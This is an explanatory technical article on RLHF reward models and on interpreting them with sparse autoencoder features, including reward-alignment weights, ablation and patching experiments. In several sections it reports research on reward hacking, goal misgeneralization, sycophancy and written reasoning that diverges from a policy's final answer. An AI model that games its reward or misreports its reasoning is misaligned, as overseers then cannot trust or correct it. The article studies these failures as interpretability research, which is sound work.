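# Describing what reward models and trained policies optimize with sparse autoencoder features

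## Background: reward models, policies and sparse autoencoders

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a language model's response. Developers train it on human choices between responses, then train a language model to write responses that score well. Neither network comes with a description of what it favors, but sparse autoencoders can help produce one. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many components, called features, which people can often label in plain language, such as "numbered lists" or "errors in computer code". Researchers have used these labelled features to describe what reward models score highly and what the language models trained with them optimize.

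### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The whole training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimize the language model against the reward model. The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 further prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

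The reward model begins as a copy of the instruction-following language model. A language model normally ends in a layer that converts its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, into a score for every token (word or word fragment) that could come next. Ouyang and colleagues removed that layer and trained the network to output a single number instead. In the design that Lambert gives as the default, the network reads the prompt and response together, and a small linear layer turns its activations at the last token into the score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a paper on a software library for examining reward models, writes this step as r = w·h + b, where r is the score, h the vector of activations, w a fixed vector of output weights and b a constant.

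A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the human choices. For a prompt x, a chosen response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, it sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of two points for the chosen response gives 0.88, and a deficit of two points gives 0.12. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 0.13 for the two-point lead, 0.69 for the tie and 2.13 for the two-point deficit. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly affect the model most.

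Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding the same amount to every score for one prompt doesn't change the probabilities, the loss or the ranking. A score of 7 on its own therefore has no fixed meaning, since it could belong to a poor answer to one question and an excellent answer to another. Ouyang and colleagues used this property to shift their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

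In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how the offsets between prompts affect comparisons of scores across prompts. They pooled responses to many prompts and kept the 30 percent with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. The subtraction preserves the ranking of responses within each prompt, but it replaced 23 to 50 percent of the selected responses. The average human rating of the selection fell for all six reward models in the core test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The offsets evidently held some useful information, even in the three models trained on preference pairs alone. But the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain the offsets, so it cannot guarantee that they hold this information. It constrains only how scores compare between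 responses to the same prompt. A feature that tracks the topic of the question and is equally active on both responses therefore cancels out of the comparison, however strongly it moves the raw score.

In the last step the language model becomes the policy, the model whose behavior the developers train. It receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximize is

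average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the current policy and π₀ the model from which training started. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart. In practice, developers estimate it by taking responses that the policy has just written and subtracting the log-probability that π₀ assigns to them from the log-probability that π assigns. A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt again changes nothing, because no choice of response can gain or lose by it.

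The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Lambert recounts a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer came with gains on the other. This pattern is usually called over-optimization. The training score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls.

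RLHF is now one of several training stages, so a single reward model is only one source of a current model's behavior. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train separate specialist models and then train one final model to match them all. Much of the reinforcement learning for the specialists uses tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Four meanings of "what it optimizes"

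The phrase "what a model optimizes" can refer to what the annotators preferred, what the reward model scores highly, the objective developers trained the policy on, or what the policy actually pursues. Each can differ from the one before it.

Annotators don't always agree, and what they prefer depends partly on who they are and what instructions they receive. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured the preference for responses that agree with the user in three public datasets. They took the share of pairs in which the more agreeable response was preferred and subtracted the share in which the less agreeable one was. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers play the part of users, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where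 real users vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators across five countries. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one.

A reward model has to generalize from human choices, so its scores can conflict with them. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by the contractors who had supplied their training data, and 69.6 percent of those made by held-out contractors. The errors can be systematic. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one of five traits (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) while keeping the rest of the content as constant as they could. They then had human judges compare 100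 of the resulting pairs per trait. The reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4 percent of cases. On average, the exaggerated traits correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with the human ones. A model can learn to favor such a trait from a slight imbalance in its training data. When only one response in a training pair used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time.

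A closer fit to the data would not remove every gap. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyzes annotators who judge partly by habit, for example by favoring familiar formats or concise answers when they are not paying close attention. Bradley–Terry scores can represent a consistent habit of this kind, so the fitted reward includes it as if it were a considered preference. Nobody can tell the two apart from the comparisons alone without further assumptions.

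The policy's training objective differs in turn from the reward model's scores. It includes the drift penalty and covers only the prompts in the training set and the responses the policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a starting policy tends to produce, training is slow, however accurately the reward model ranks responses in general. Policies can therefore learn at very different speeds from the same reward model. Other training stages add their own objectives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an automated judge, using grading rules that either stressed or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the rules that stressed these values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement, though no human preference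 for flattery was involved.

A policy can do well on its training objective and still pursue a different goal. This is called goal misgeneralization. In the classic case, a game-playing agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the end. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reproduces this in language models with training questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was correct on every training question, but the policy learned to choose answers by their position. The paper also tracks cases where the model's written reasoning supports the correct answer but its final choice is the rewarded letter, so a policy's written output is not a reliable guide to what it pursues.

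Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give the most systematic evidence, though in a toy setting. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given color and shape in a maze, and gave some of them a second training stage with a different object. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects. Training had never rewarded any choice between such pairs, but the agents still chose coherently. A single score per object, fitted to part of the data, correctly predicted in 89.7 percent of held-out pairings which object an agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than color, and a preference for features of the first goal survived training on the second. These are small image-reading networks, and language models may not behave the same way, but the result rules out the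 assumption that the latest reward determines what a policy pursues.

A feature description can be about any of the four. Features that predict annotators' choices describe a dataset, and features that change a reward model's score describe that reward model. Neither is direct evidence of what a trained policy optimizes.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most neurons, the individual numbers in a network's activation vectors, don't correspond to single concepts. One neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network has far more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so each concept cannot have its own neuron. Some neurons do represent a single concept, possibly one of the most frequent or important. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about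 Large Language Models* (2026) describes the remaining concepts geometrically, as directions in the space of activations that are not at right angles to one another.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. The first neuron has the same value for the second and third concepts, and the second neuron is zero for the first concept but nonzero for the other two, so neither neuron matches a single concept. Yet if only one concept is present at a time, the activation vector identifies it. A network can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons if few of them occur together, and sparse autoencoders exploit this sparsity.

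### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the network under study, whose own weights stay fixed. It has two layers. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each feature i:

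fᵢ(x) = ReLU( eᵢ·x + bᵢ ).

Here eᵢ and bᵢ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation vector from the features that remain active:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Each dᵢ is a learned direction in activation space, and c is a constant vector. A feature is one of these directions together with its strength on a given text, and the full set of features is the dictionary. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of x that the sum does not reproduce.

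With many more features than neurons, an autoencoder free to use all of them could copy its input without finding any structure. Training therefore needs a rule that keeps most features at zero. Templeton and colleagues added an L1 penalty, which charges for the total strength of the active features:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, while still rebuilding the same vector.

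*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the L1 penalty with a rule called TopK. The encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero, and the loss is just the reconstruction term. The L1 penalty pulls all strengths toward zero, including those of features that belong in the sum, and it controls the number of active features only indirectly, so researchers have to find a suitable λ by trial and error. TopK sets that number directly, and in OpenAI's tests it also reconstructed activations more accurately than the L1 version with the same number of active features.

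Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues cut the share of dead features to 7 percent in a 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4.

Reconstruction error is a more serious problem. The Claude dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructed ones, its ability to predict text dropped to the level of a model trained with 10 percent as much computing power. A reward model's score depends on the whole activation vector, so it may depend partly on information that no feature captures.

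Templeton and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoder features showed anything that individual neurons did not, by comparing a random sample of features with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 percent of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. A language model also predicted activity on new text more accurately from its explanations of features than from its explanations of neurons.

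### How features get their labels

Training a sparse autoencoder produces feature directions but doesn't label them. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active (the top 20, in the displays by Templeton and colleagues) and look for what they have in common. With millions of features to label, researchers usually have a language model read the texts and write the labels. As a further check, they have a model rate how well a label fits texts across the feature's whole range of activity. For four features picked for their simple meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the labels fit closely at high activity and less closely at low activity, where the bridge feature also responded to other landmarks.

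Labeling a feature well requires more than reading the examples that activate it most strongly. Researchers labeled one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet as errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program, which alone might suggest "typos" or "Python typos", but it also responded to bugs in two other programming languages and to division by zero, and it did not respond to misspellings in English prose. The researchers then set the feature to three times its normal maximum while the model processed a correct program, and the model produced an error message. This intervention is stronger evidence than the examples because it shows that the feature affects the output in the way the label predicts.

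Labels tend to err by being too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that responds to the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well on a common automated test because it covers every case in which the feature is active, and the test gives little weight to the many cases in which the word occurs but the feature is inactive. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, where features are more specific. The difference could matter a great deal in a reward model, because "apologies" and "apologies before a refusal" would suggest quite different things about what it rewards.

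### A learned vocabulary or a prepared one

To find out what a reward model favors, an investigator can start with a list of candidate traits. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with their five traits, and Nadaf's library includes probes for length, confidence, formatting, sycophancy and repetition. A prepared list is useful because its concepts have clear meanings, and because an investigator can build pairs of responses that differ mainly in one trait and measure the effect on the reward model's scores.

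But such a test can only measure the traits on the list. Lambert mentions policies that learned to repeat rare tokens because a quirk of reward-model training had given those tokens high scores, and few people would think to write a probe for that. A prepared concept can also cover the wrong set of behaviors. The three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined reward agreement with valid factual claims, which is not a flaw, and a single probe for "agreement" would not distinguish this from agreement that misleads the user. Gao and colleagues, who checked dictionaries against 61 prepared classification tasks, similarly warn that this check relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

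A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from the model's activations before anyone has chosen what to look for. The investigator then checks which features go with a higher or lower score. This can reveal candidates that nobody had suspected, divided as finely or as coarsely as the model separates them. The library by Nadaf includes this method alongside its prepared probes.

The investigator's preconceptions can still enter when a person or a language model labels a feature. A dictionary can also lack the feature that matters, and Templeton and colleagues state that theirs are incomplete. Dictionaries take a lot of compute to train, and whether they are worth it compared with simpler methods is a separate question. The argument for using them here is only that they suggest more hypotheses, which an investigator must then test like any others.

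The resulting description is a list of labelled features, each with a signed weight. For a reward model, the weight can come from comparing the feature's direction with the output weights w. A made-up list might give +0.8 to "step-by-step instructions", +0.3 to "praise for the user's question" and −0.6 to "refusal to answer". Each weight is the predicted change in score per unit of the feature's activity. If two responses to one prompt differ only in that the first activates the praise feature at strength 2, the first should score 0.6 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference corresponds to a predicted 65 percent chance that people prefer the first response.

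## How a reward is written as a sum over features

The weights in a feature description come from combining the reward model's score formula, r = w·h + b, with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of the same activation vector, h ≈ c + Σ fᵢdᵢ. Nadaf substitutes the second formula into the first:

r ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ) + w·c + b.

The terms w·c and b are the same for every response. Each remaining term is the product of a feature's strength fᵢ, which depends on the text, and the dot product w·dᵢ, which Nadaf calls the feature's reward alignment. Reward alignment depends only on the reward model and the dictionary, so an investigator can calculate it for every feature without running the reward model on any text. Adding the term w·e, where e is the reconstruction error, makes the approximation exact.

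A feature's alignment depends on the length of its direction dᵢ. Doubling dᵢ and halving fᵢ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles the alignment. Nadaf's library therefore rescales every direction to length one during training, which makes the alignments of different features comparable. A feature with a high alignment still contributes little if it is rarely active.

### A worked example

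Suppose a user asks for a recipe and the dictionary has only three features. The labels and numbers here are made up.

| Feature | Reward alignment | Strength on chosen response | Strength on rejected response | Contribution to the score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 0.8 |
| Unsupported claims | −1.2 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.2 × (0 − 1.5) = 1.8 |
| Cooking | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 × (3 − 3) = 0 |

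Leaving out the constants, the chosen response scores 1.6 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.9 and the rejected one 0.8 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −0.7. The gap is 2.6, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a probability of about 0.93 that people prefer the chosen response. Most of the gap, 1.8, comes from a feature that is not active on the chosen response. The cooking feature is the most active of the three on both responses, but it does not affect the gap because it adds 0.3 to both scores.

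Now suppose the reward model's actual scores differ by 3.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.96. The description accounts for 84 percent of this gap. The remaining 0.5 must come from the reconstruction errors of the two responses, because the constants cancel in the subtraction. An investigator can calculate this remainder for any pair, but it has no label.

### Where the sum stops being exact

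Only the part of the reconstruction error that lies along w affects the score. A dictionary can therefore explain most of the variance in the activations, the usual measure of quality, and still miss what the reward model rewards, if the score depends on the small part left over. This measure can also be misleading when most of the variance lies along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in some language models, a few extremely large activations put up to 99.9 percent of the variance along one direction. A dictionary that reproduces this direction well can explain 99.96 percent of the total variance while missing 33 percent of the variance in all other directions.

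The same direction makes the descriptions unstable, because it has no unique breakdown into features and each training run builds it from different ones. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one dictionary had no match in a second dictionary trained on the same model. Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of the top 50 features that had a match from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent.

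For a reward model, comparing the feature sum with actual score differences is a more direct check than variance explained. A LessWrong post on a 7-billion-parameter reward model, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, reports features with large effects on the score, but these did not account for all of the reward differences. Using dictionaries trained on a different model is another source of error. *SteerRM* (2026) uses dictionaries trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, before any reward training, so it first has to test which one best preserves the reward model's behavior. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead trains the reward head directly on feature strengths, so the score is computed from the features without a reconstruction step.

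Layer normalization also complicates the sum. Most language models divide the final activation vector by its overall size before applying the output layer. If the dictionary describes the vector before this step, a feature's contribution depends on everything else in the vector. A contribution of 1.6 becomes 0.8 if the divisor is 2 and 0.4 if it is 4, and the two responses in a pair can have different divisors. Training the dictionary on normalized vectors avoids the problem. Nadaf instead treats the normalization as part of w and accepts a small inconsistency.

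One of Nadaf's experiments suggests that this approximation can work well at the end of the network. Nadaf used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available reward model with a single output, and derived directions for six concepts, including agreement, verbosity and hedging, from pairs of contrasting texts. Adding a direction to the activations (at the final layer, by default) changed the score almost linearly. For all six concepts, the change per unit added was 2.8 to 3.0 times the cosine between the concept's direction and w. The experiment tested changes within a response, so it doesn't show how much the divisor varies between responses.

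A larger problem arises when the dictionary is trained on an intermediate layer, because w·dᵢ then measures only the part of a feature's effect that doesn't pass through later layers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, and w is applied only to the final version. Later layers also take the feature as input, and their outputs can amplify, cancel or reverse its direct effect. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) traces one such indirect route from the weights alone, by calculating how the next layer's attention mechanism would use the feature to select which tokens to take information from.

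Nadaf's measurements indicate how much the direct path misses. He projected the residual stream at each layer onto w and recorded where the difference between the preferred and rejected responses first reached half its final value. In the Skywork model, this happened on average at least 90 percent of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, a second 8-billion-parameter reward model, the averages for four kinds of preference ranged from 64 to 78 percent. So even with a perfect dictionary from the middle of the Skywork model, the alignments would add up to less than half of a typical score gap.

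ArmoRM also lacks a single vector w. It computes scores for 19 separate objectives, and a gating network weights them according to the prompt, so every feature has 19 alignments. Nadaf's library averages the 19 directions by default, which can hide strong effects. With two objectives, for example, a feature with alignments of +1 and −1 would average zero, but its alignment would be 0.8 on a prompt that gives the objectives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Both responses in a pair share the same weights because they answer the same prompt, so an investigator could calculate a separate alignment for each prompt. In the concept experiment, the averaged direction predicted the sign of every effect on ArmoRM, but the ratio of effect to alignment varied by more than a factor of two.

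### Five ways to weight a feature

Reward alignment is one of several weights that researchers attach to features. The others are computed from the texts, the human choices or the rest of the network.

| Weight | How to calculate it | Is it causal? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alignment | w·dᵢ | Only for changes made directly to the vector that the reward head reads |
| Chosen-versus-rejected contrast | Average strength on chosen responses minus average strength on rejected ones | No |
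| Regression on labels | Fit a model that predicts the human choice from differences in feature strength | No |
| Attribution patching | −fᵢ (dᵢ·g), where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations | It estimates a causal effect |
| Ablation | Rerun the network with fᵢdᵢ subtracted from the activations and record the change in score | Yes |

A contrast identifies features that tend to occur with the chosen response, and *SAFER* (2025) applies this to safety features in a reward model. The contrast doesn't involve w, so a feature can have a large contrast and no influence on the score. Regression fits all features together, but it cannot reliably divide credit between features that nearly always occur together. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a small dictionary trained on differences between responses had several features that overlapped so much that their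 labels were almost identical.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) ablates a feature by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the original activation vector and letting the later layers run as usual. Starting from the original vector rather than its reconstruction leaves the reconstruction error in place, so the error does not distort the result. A related method, activation patching, replaces part of the activations with the corresponding part from another text. Both methods need a separate run of the network for every feature or component tested.

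Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. One backward pass, the calculation also used to train networks, gives the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each activation. Multiplying the gradient by the planned change in an activation gives the predicted effect. The prediction is exact if the score is a linear function of the activations, but can be far off otherwise. For example, if the score were a² and a were 3, the gradient would be 6, so the predicted effect of setting a to zero would be 6 × (−3) = −18, while the true effect would be −9.

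When the dictionary describes the reward head's input, after any normalization, the gradient is w. Attribution patching and ablation then both give −fᵢ(w·dᵢ), which is the feature's contribution to the score with the sign reversed. Reward alignment multiplied by strength is therefore a correct causal weight at this point in the network. At earlier points, the three measures can differ because other layers come between the feature and the score.

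### How well the cheaper weights predict ablation

Weights based only on observed activity can fail to predict the effect of changing a feature, even with unlimited data. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such data generally do not determine what an intervention will do. In their simplest example, two quantities are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first gives it a weight of 1, yet changing the first alone does not change the output. Similarly, if praise for the user and exclamation marks always occurred together in the data, no analysis of the data could determine which of them a reward model rewards.

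Guo and colleagues also compared the methods on four ordinary language models, using tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They ablated single features and checked whether the probability of the correct answer rose or fell as predicted. Gradient-based predictions had the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for regression-based predictions. The comparison puts regression at some disadvantage, because it used only the last token and so predicted no change for features active earlier in the text, which counted as an error. But the regression weights were also far too large. For features chosen by the size of their regression weight, the typical weight was more than a hundred times the effect of a small push along the feature's direction.

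Tiwari and colleagues tested whether a feature's alignment with a vector w predicts its effect on a model's answers. Their w came from a truth probe, a linear function that separates true from false statements using the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They ranked 16,384 features by alignment, measured as the size of w·dᵢ, and ablated the top 16, which changed the model's true-or-false answer on 6.1 percent of statements. Ablating 16 features selected by both alignment and strength changed the answer on 17.6 percent, and ablating random features changed it on 0.8 percent.

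Researchers add a probe to a finished model to measure something, whereas a reward model uses w to compute its output. The effect of each ablation on the probe's own reading is therefore the more relevant result for reward models. Ablating the features with the highest alignment changed the reading by 16 percent, and ablating those selected with strength taken into account changed it by 40 percent. The second set had an advantage because the researchers chose it by fitting the probe's reading, but only 3 of its 16 features were also in the first set. A list of a reward model's most aligned features may likewise omit many of those that contribute most to its scores. Ranking features by their average contribution to score gaps would address this.

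Attribution patching accounts for strength, but its accuracy depends on the size of the change. Guo and colleagues found that it predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features when they pushed the activations by as much as the feature's highest observed strength. At five times that amount, most predictions were off by more than half of the predicted effect. Earlier results were worse, possibly because replacing the entire output of a network component can be a much larger change than removing one feature. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak relation between estimated and actual effects for connections between components (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large as the actual effects.

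The method can also miss important components. *AtP* (2024) describes saturated attention, where the network attends so strongly to one token that a small change makes no difference and the gradient is close to zero, although a large change would matter. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects the estimate by adding a term for the curvature of the score, which in the a² example would change −18 to exactly −9. In tests on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80 percent of the error to four components, so measuring a few effects exactly can remove much of it. For a reward model, a sensible procedure is to use gradients to find candidate features and then ablate the ones that matter to the conclusion.

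### The reward-lens experiments

Nadaf compared direct contributions with intervention effects in two reward models, the Skywork model and ArmoRM, but for sublayers instead of features. Each transformer layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. Both models have 32 layers and therefore 64 sublayers. Each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, so the score splits into a sum over sublayers just as it splits into a sum over features. Nadaf calls the dot product of w and a sublayer's output that sublayer's "attribution". Unlike attribution patching, this is a direct projection onto w and uses no gradients.

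To measure causal effects, he used activation patching. He copied one sublayer's output from a run on the rejected response into a run on the preferred response, let the rest of the network continue, and recorded the change in score. He ranked the 64 sublayers by the size of their direct contribution and again by the size of their patching effect, and compared the two rankings with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

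| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLP sublayers had the largest direct contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but their patching effects were close to zero. The first two MLP sublayers and the first attention sublayer had the largest patching effects, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09 points. On the correctness pair, attention sublayers nearer the middle of the network had the largest patching effects.

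Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy: parallel paths can compensate for a change to a late sublayer, but nothing later in the network can compensate for damage to an early one. This explanation doesn't work for the last MLP sublayer. Only the final normalization and the reward head come after it, so changing its output at the last token should change the score substantially.

A more likely explanation is how the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position and stops where the shorter response ends. If the rejected response is shorter, the last token of the preferred response keeps its original activations, and the reward head computes the score from that token alone. Patching the last MLP sublayer then cannot affect the score, and patching other late sublayers can affect it only through the few attention sublayers that follow.

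Copying by position may also inflate the early effects. Once the two responses diverge, it replaces one word's activations with those of a different word, so the later layers receive scrambled input. The largest early effect, 30.31 points, is almost five times the average score gap of 6.4 points between preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness category. An effect that large looks more like damage to the input than the removal of whatever made the response better. Nadaf warns that patching can push activations outside their normal range, and the library includes an optional check for this.

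The sample is also very small. Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, the first in its category, so each model's mean covers only three pairs. This is partly because patching all 64 sublayers took about 30 minutes per pair, while calculating the direct contributions took about 10 seconds. A sublayer's output also mixes many features, so a poor result for sublayers does not imply an equally poor result for features at the final layer, where direct contributions and patching effects should agree algebraically. The experiments give good reason to distrust direct contributions from earlier in the network, but they are weak evidence about reward alignment at the final layer.

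### The missing test on features

Nadaf lists the feature-level decomposition as the next experiment and asks whether a few features have much larger alignments than the rest, and whether a small number of features can account for most of the variation in reward on new texts. If both are true, a short list of labelled features could describe a reward model well, but if the reward is spread over thousands of features, any short list would leave most of it out.

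As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have answered these questions. Related work has used features or the reward head for other purposes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) ranks features by how much their strength rises when a text is reworded without a change in meaning. *HARVE* (2026), which cites Nadaf's library, edits the reward head to make it harder to exploit.

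In the closest study, *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between the chosen and rejected activation vectors at the reward heads of five models. They used extra training signals to tie selected features to known traits such as length, confidence and sycophancy. To make a reward model less sensitive to a trait, they removed part or all of the component of w along a direction associated with that trait. Removing all of the component along a feature's own direction dᵢ would set that feature's reward alignment to zero.

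Editing along the features' own directions raised accuracy on three benchmarks of biased comparisons by only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points on average. For each trait, Liu and colleagues then switched to the covariance between the activations and the feature's strength, a direction that includes everything in the activations that tends to rise and fall with the feature. Edits along these directions raised accuracy by 6.0 to 15.7 points.

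A bias toward long responses may therefore affect the score through many directions at once, and the alignment of a single "length" feature would then greatly understate it. The decoder directions may also have been poor, since training had to balance reconstruction against the extra signals. Benchmark accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations, but Nadaf's proposed experiment could help, because it would measure how much of the reward the features explain together. He estimates that training the required dictionary for one layer takes 8 to 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

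## What predicts human choices in preference datasets

Sparse autoencoders can also describe preference data before anyone trains a reward model on it. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied them to seven datasets to find how the two responses in a preference pair tend to differ, and which of those differences predict the choice between them. The features come from text embeddings, which are vectors that a general-purpose model computes to represent the meaning of a text. The results are therefore statistical evidence about the data that reward models learn from, not about any reward model's activations.

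### From response pairs to labelled features

Movva and colleagues convert the two responses in each pair, A and B, into embeddings of 1,536 numbers and subtract B's embedding from A's. They train a separate sparse autoencoder on these differences for each dataset. Each has a dictionary of only 32 features, about four of which are active on a typical pair. Larger dictionaries contained more near-duplicates and predicted choices no better, because two answers to the same prompt differ in comparatively few ways. But larger dictionaries also contained more distinct features. On Community Alignment, a dictionary of 128 features had 72 distinct ones, while a dictionary of 32 had 24. The lists this method produces therefore cover the main differences but not all of them.

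Movva and colleagues keep negative strengths. On an emoji feature, +2 means A uses more emojis, −2 means B does, and 0 means the feature does not distinguish them. Setting negative strengths to zero, as ReLU does, would make a pair in which only B uses emojis look the same as a pair in which neither response does.

To label a feature, Movva and colleagues give GPT-5 five response pairs on which the feature is strongly active and ask what separates the responses. They repeat this with other pairs until they have five candidate labels. A smaller model then reads 300 more pairs on which the feature is active and marks whether each label fits response A better (+1), response B better (−1) or neither (0). A label's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's activation strengths. The researchers keep the label with the highest fidelity and drop the feature from the analysis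 if that correlation is not statistically significant.

This test removes labels that fit no better than chance, but it doesn't guarantee a close fit. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average fidelity was 0.33. Labels passed for 16 to 31 of the 32 features, depending on the dataset. In a comparison across all seven datasets, the sparse autoencoder produced an average of 19.6 features with passing labels, while principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in data, produced 4.9.

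The last step relates each remaining feature to the annotators' choices with a separate logistic regression:

P(A preferred) = σ( α + βz + γℓ ).

Here z is the feature's strength, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. Annotators in many datasets favor longer responses, so without the length term the fit would attribute the effect of length to features such as "detailed explanations".

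To make the effect easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues calculate how much response A's predicted win rate changes when the feature is in A rather than B, with the difference in length held constant. They put the responses in random order, so an effect of −31 percentage points means that the response with the feature wins about 34.5 percent of the time and the other response about 65.5 percent. Because each feature has its own regression, the effects of overlapping features can't be added together.

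### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the two responses in a pair, so that choosing one could reveal a preference about that feature. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response people choose. For example, if the two responses in every pair took the same view of life, whether secular or traditional, the dataset could not measure which view annotators prefer.

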